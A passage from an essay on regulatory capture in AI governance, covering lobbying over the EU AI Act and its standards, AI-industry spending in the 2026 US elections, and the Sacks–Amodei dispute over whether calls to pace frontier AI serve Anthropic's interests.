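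Legal scholars disagree about how often technology companies seek rules that hold back competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that they have seldom lobbied for rules that keep competitors out. It predicts that an AI regulator would also face pressure from groups whose work AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers and media companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that large technology companies often promote standards that match their own practices, knowing that competitors with fewer resources will struggle to comply. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues much the same.

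### Mistral and the EU AI Act

The digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than 50% in four years, to $175 million in 2025, according to Chatham House, a British think tank. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that industry had 77% of the registered meetings on AI with senior members of the European Commission in 2023. These figures measure lobbying effort and access to officials, which do not always get companies what they want.

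Carpenter and Moss's test can be applied more closely to the dispute over Mistral, a French AI start-up. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted 499 to 28 for a version of the AI Act that put binding duties on developers of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had helped found Mistral, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company. In November France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the binding duties with codes of conduct that would carry no penalties at first.

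The governments did not win that central demand. The final law put some duties on all general-purpose models but reserved the strictest, such as testing for severe risks, for the most powerful. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Open models outside the group are exempt from some of the paperwork.

There is fairly good evidence that the duties were in the public interest, because an elected parliament had voted for them by a huge majority. A reasonable government could still have thought that they would hurt European companies without making anyone safer. The industry's lobbying is well documented, but the evidence that it changed policy is weaker, because the French government already wanted a competitor to the American companies and might have opposed the duties anyway. Chatham House blames France and Germany for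 weakening the rules and notes that both were worried about competitiveness. Mistral probably helped to loosen the law slightly, but it was far from controlling it.

Less than three months after the deal on the law, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. This embarrassed officials who had defended the company as an independent European champion.

### Who writes the details

The AI Act set duties for developers of general-purpose models but left the details to a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that AI developers had their own workshops with the experts who drafted the code, while civil society had fewer chances to comment. Most large developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code is voluntary,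 though companies that don't sign must still obey the Act.

A European standards committee called JTC 21 writes the detailed rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Once the EU has approved the committee's standards, regulators will presume that a company following them complies with the law. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) found that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. These figures don't show who won the arguments, and companies have much of the expertise. But companies can also pay people to attend years of technical meetings, which few charities can afford.

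JTC 21 missed its deadlines, which became a reason to postpone the law. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused at first, then proposed a postponement in November, arguing that companies could not comply without finished standards. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk AI from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

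The companies openly asked for a delay and got most of it. The American government was also pressing the EU to loosen its technology rules, so the companies' lobbying may not fully explain the delay. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suspected that some companies were deliberately slowing the work of standards bodies, but offered no proof. A treaty that takes effect only once technical standards are ready would give companies the same opportunity to delay it.

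### Money in the 2026 American elections

American law lets groups called super PACs raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. One of these, Leading the Future, wants light national rules instead of state AI laws and had raised about $125 million by the end of 2025. Its donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta put about $65 million into its own groups, mainly for state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. On these early figures, companies and investors who wanted lighter rules had contributed more than nine times as much as Anthropic, although Public First Action also sought other donors.

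Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law and was running for Congress. Some of its advertisements didn't mention AI and instead attacked him for having worked at Palantir, because of the company's work on immigration enforcement. The result of such a race is weak evidence of what voters think of AI rules, but other politicians can still conclude that sponsoring such rules is risky.

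A threat to spend money may be enough to influence policymakers. In 2023, Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said many elected officials took this to mean that the firm opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI.

### Whether calls for pacing are capture

Companies that ask for stricter rules face the charge that they want to burden their rivals. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks now helps lead the president's council of science advisers.

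His best argument is that audits and evaluators cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that big laboratories can absorb these costs while makers of small custom models cannot. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture gives an idea of the scale. If Anthropic invests $1 billion over five years, it will pay $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. The same bill would be twice the revenue of a start-up that takes in $100 million a year.

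Sacks also objected in October to a draft bill that he attributed to Anthropic. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as frontier AI, and he warned that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Anthropic had used the same figure when it asked Congress in June for mandatory testing, Quartz (2026) reported. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do that many calculations in about a month. At an illustrative rent of $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Sacks is therefore right that a fixed threshold will catch more companies as computing gets cheaper, unless the law adds a test of company size.

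Sacks would rather let the leading companies slow down on their own. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks opposed an antitrust waiver, which he said would let them form a "cartel", and wanted product liability to discipline them. In August he had warned that a "DMV for AI", named after the American offices that license drivers, would leave models waiting in long queues while China moved ahead. Liability works poorly when a disaster causes more damage than a company can pay for. Sacks is also a venture capitalist, and Wei and colleagues caution that accusations of capture sometimes serve the accuser's interests.

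Amodei answered the charge on X in August, writing that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. He said that California's 2025 AI safety law, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that the federal tests he favours would be stricter for frontier models than for weaker ones. He slightly overstated the California exemption. The law's main duties apply only to large companies, but any developer that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a report on it, whatever its revenue.

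Pacing does not fit the usual picture of regulatory capture well, because it slows the leading company. Suppose the leader must wait 90 days before using each new model to build the next, while a follower six months behind does not have to wait. If they otherwise move at the same speed, the follower catches up after two waits. But once the follower reaches the frontier, the rule applies to it too, so it could still find it hard to overtake the leader.

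Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, accepts that large companies find rules easier to follow than small ones do, but doubts that this ends competition. San Francisco regulates its restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000 of them. But opening a restaurant is much cheaper than training a frontier model, and the cost of computing may keep newcomers out whatever the rules are.

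Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, worries that Amodei's plan would let the industry regulate itself too gently. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks that Amodei is sincere but that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, because they would require competitors to adopt testing and auditing practices that it already follows. Banks accept government supervisors in their offices because the law requires it and regulators can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's staff and earns a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

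Amodei's call in November for mandatory rules partly answers Karpf, who was writing about the voluntary plan of September, but it leaves open who would pay the evaluators. Amodei also wrote that the "race to the top" works better when Anthropic is the leading company. He presents this as a tension, because being ahead also speeds up the field, but that belief gives him a public-spirited reason to want rules under which Anthropic stays ahead.

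EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) suggests that a slowdown might also help the leading companies by putting off harsher laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, and by giving them time to earn back what they have spent.

The charge of capture is still a prediction by Carpenter and Moss's test, because there is no policy shift to examine. VandeHei and Allen noted in early December that Amodei's September essay had produced no new laws. Critics can already compare drafts, however, and a bill that exempted small developers and had the government choose and pay the evaluators would be hard to explain as a plan to protect Anthropic.

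### Protected companies as enforcers

A limit that protects established companies from newcomers also gives them a reason to comply with it. In the repeated game described earlier, a company needed a discount factor of at least 0.56 to resist cheating. If this protection adds 2 to the company's payoff in each period while the agreement lasts, including a period in which it cheats undetected, the payoffs become 12 for restraint and 17 for cheating, while racing stays at 6. The threshold then falls to (17 − 12)/(17 − 6), or 0.45.

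The Montreal Protocol may be an example of corporate influence on international rules. DuPont, the largest maker of ozone-depleting gases, resisted limits on them for years but supported an international agreement from 1986. It was developing substitutes that it could sell at higher prices once governments restricted the old products. Historians disagree about how much this mattered compared with the scientific evidence and the threat of stricter American rules.

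Companies that a limit protects from competition may help enforce it as well as obey it, as Norwegian whalers did with Onassis's fleet. That protection would leave customers with higher prices and fewer choices. It would also give the companies a reason to oppose letting newcomers in later, even if the danger had passed.

A company would gain by reporting a competitor's violations of AI limits, but not by reporting a practice that the whole industry shares. It would have even less reason to expose a secret programme run by its own government, which might be one of its customers.
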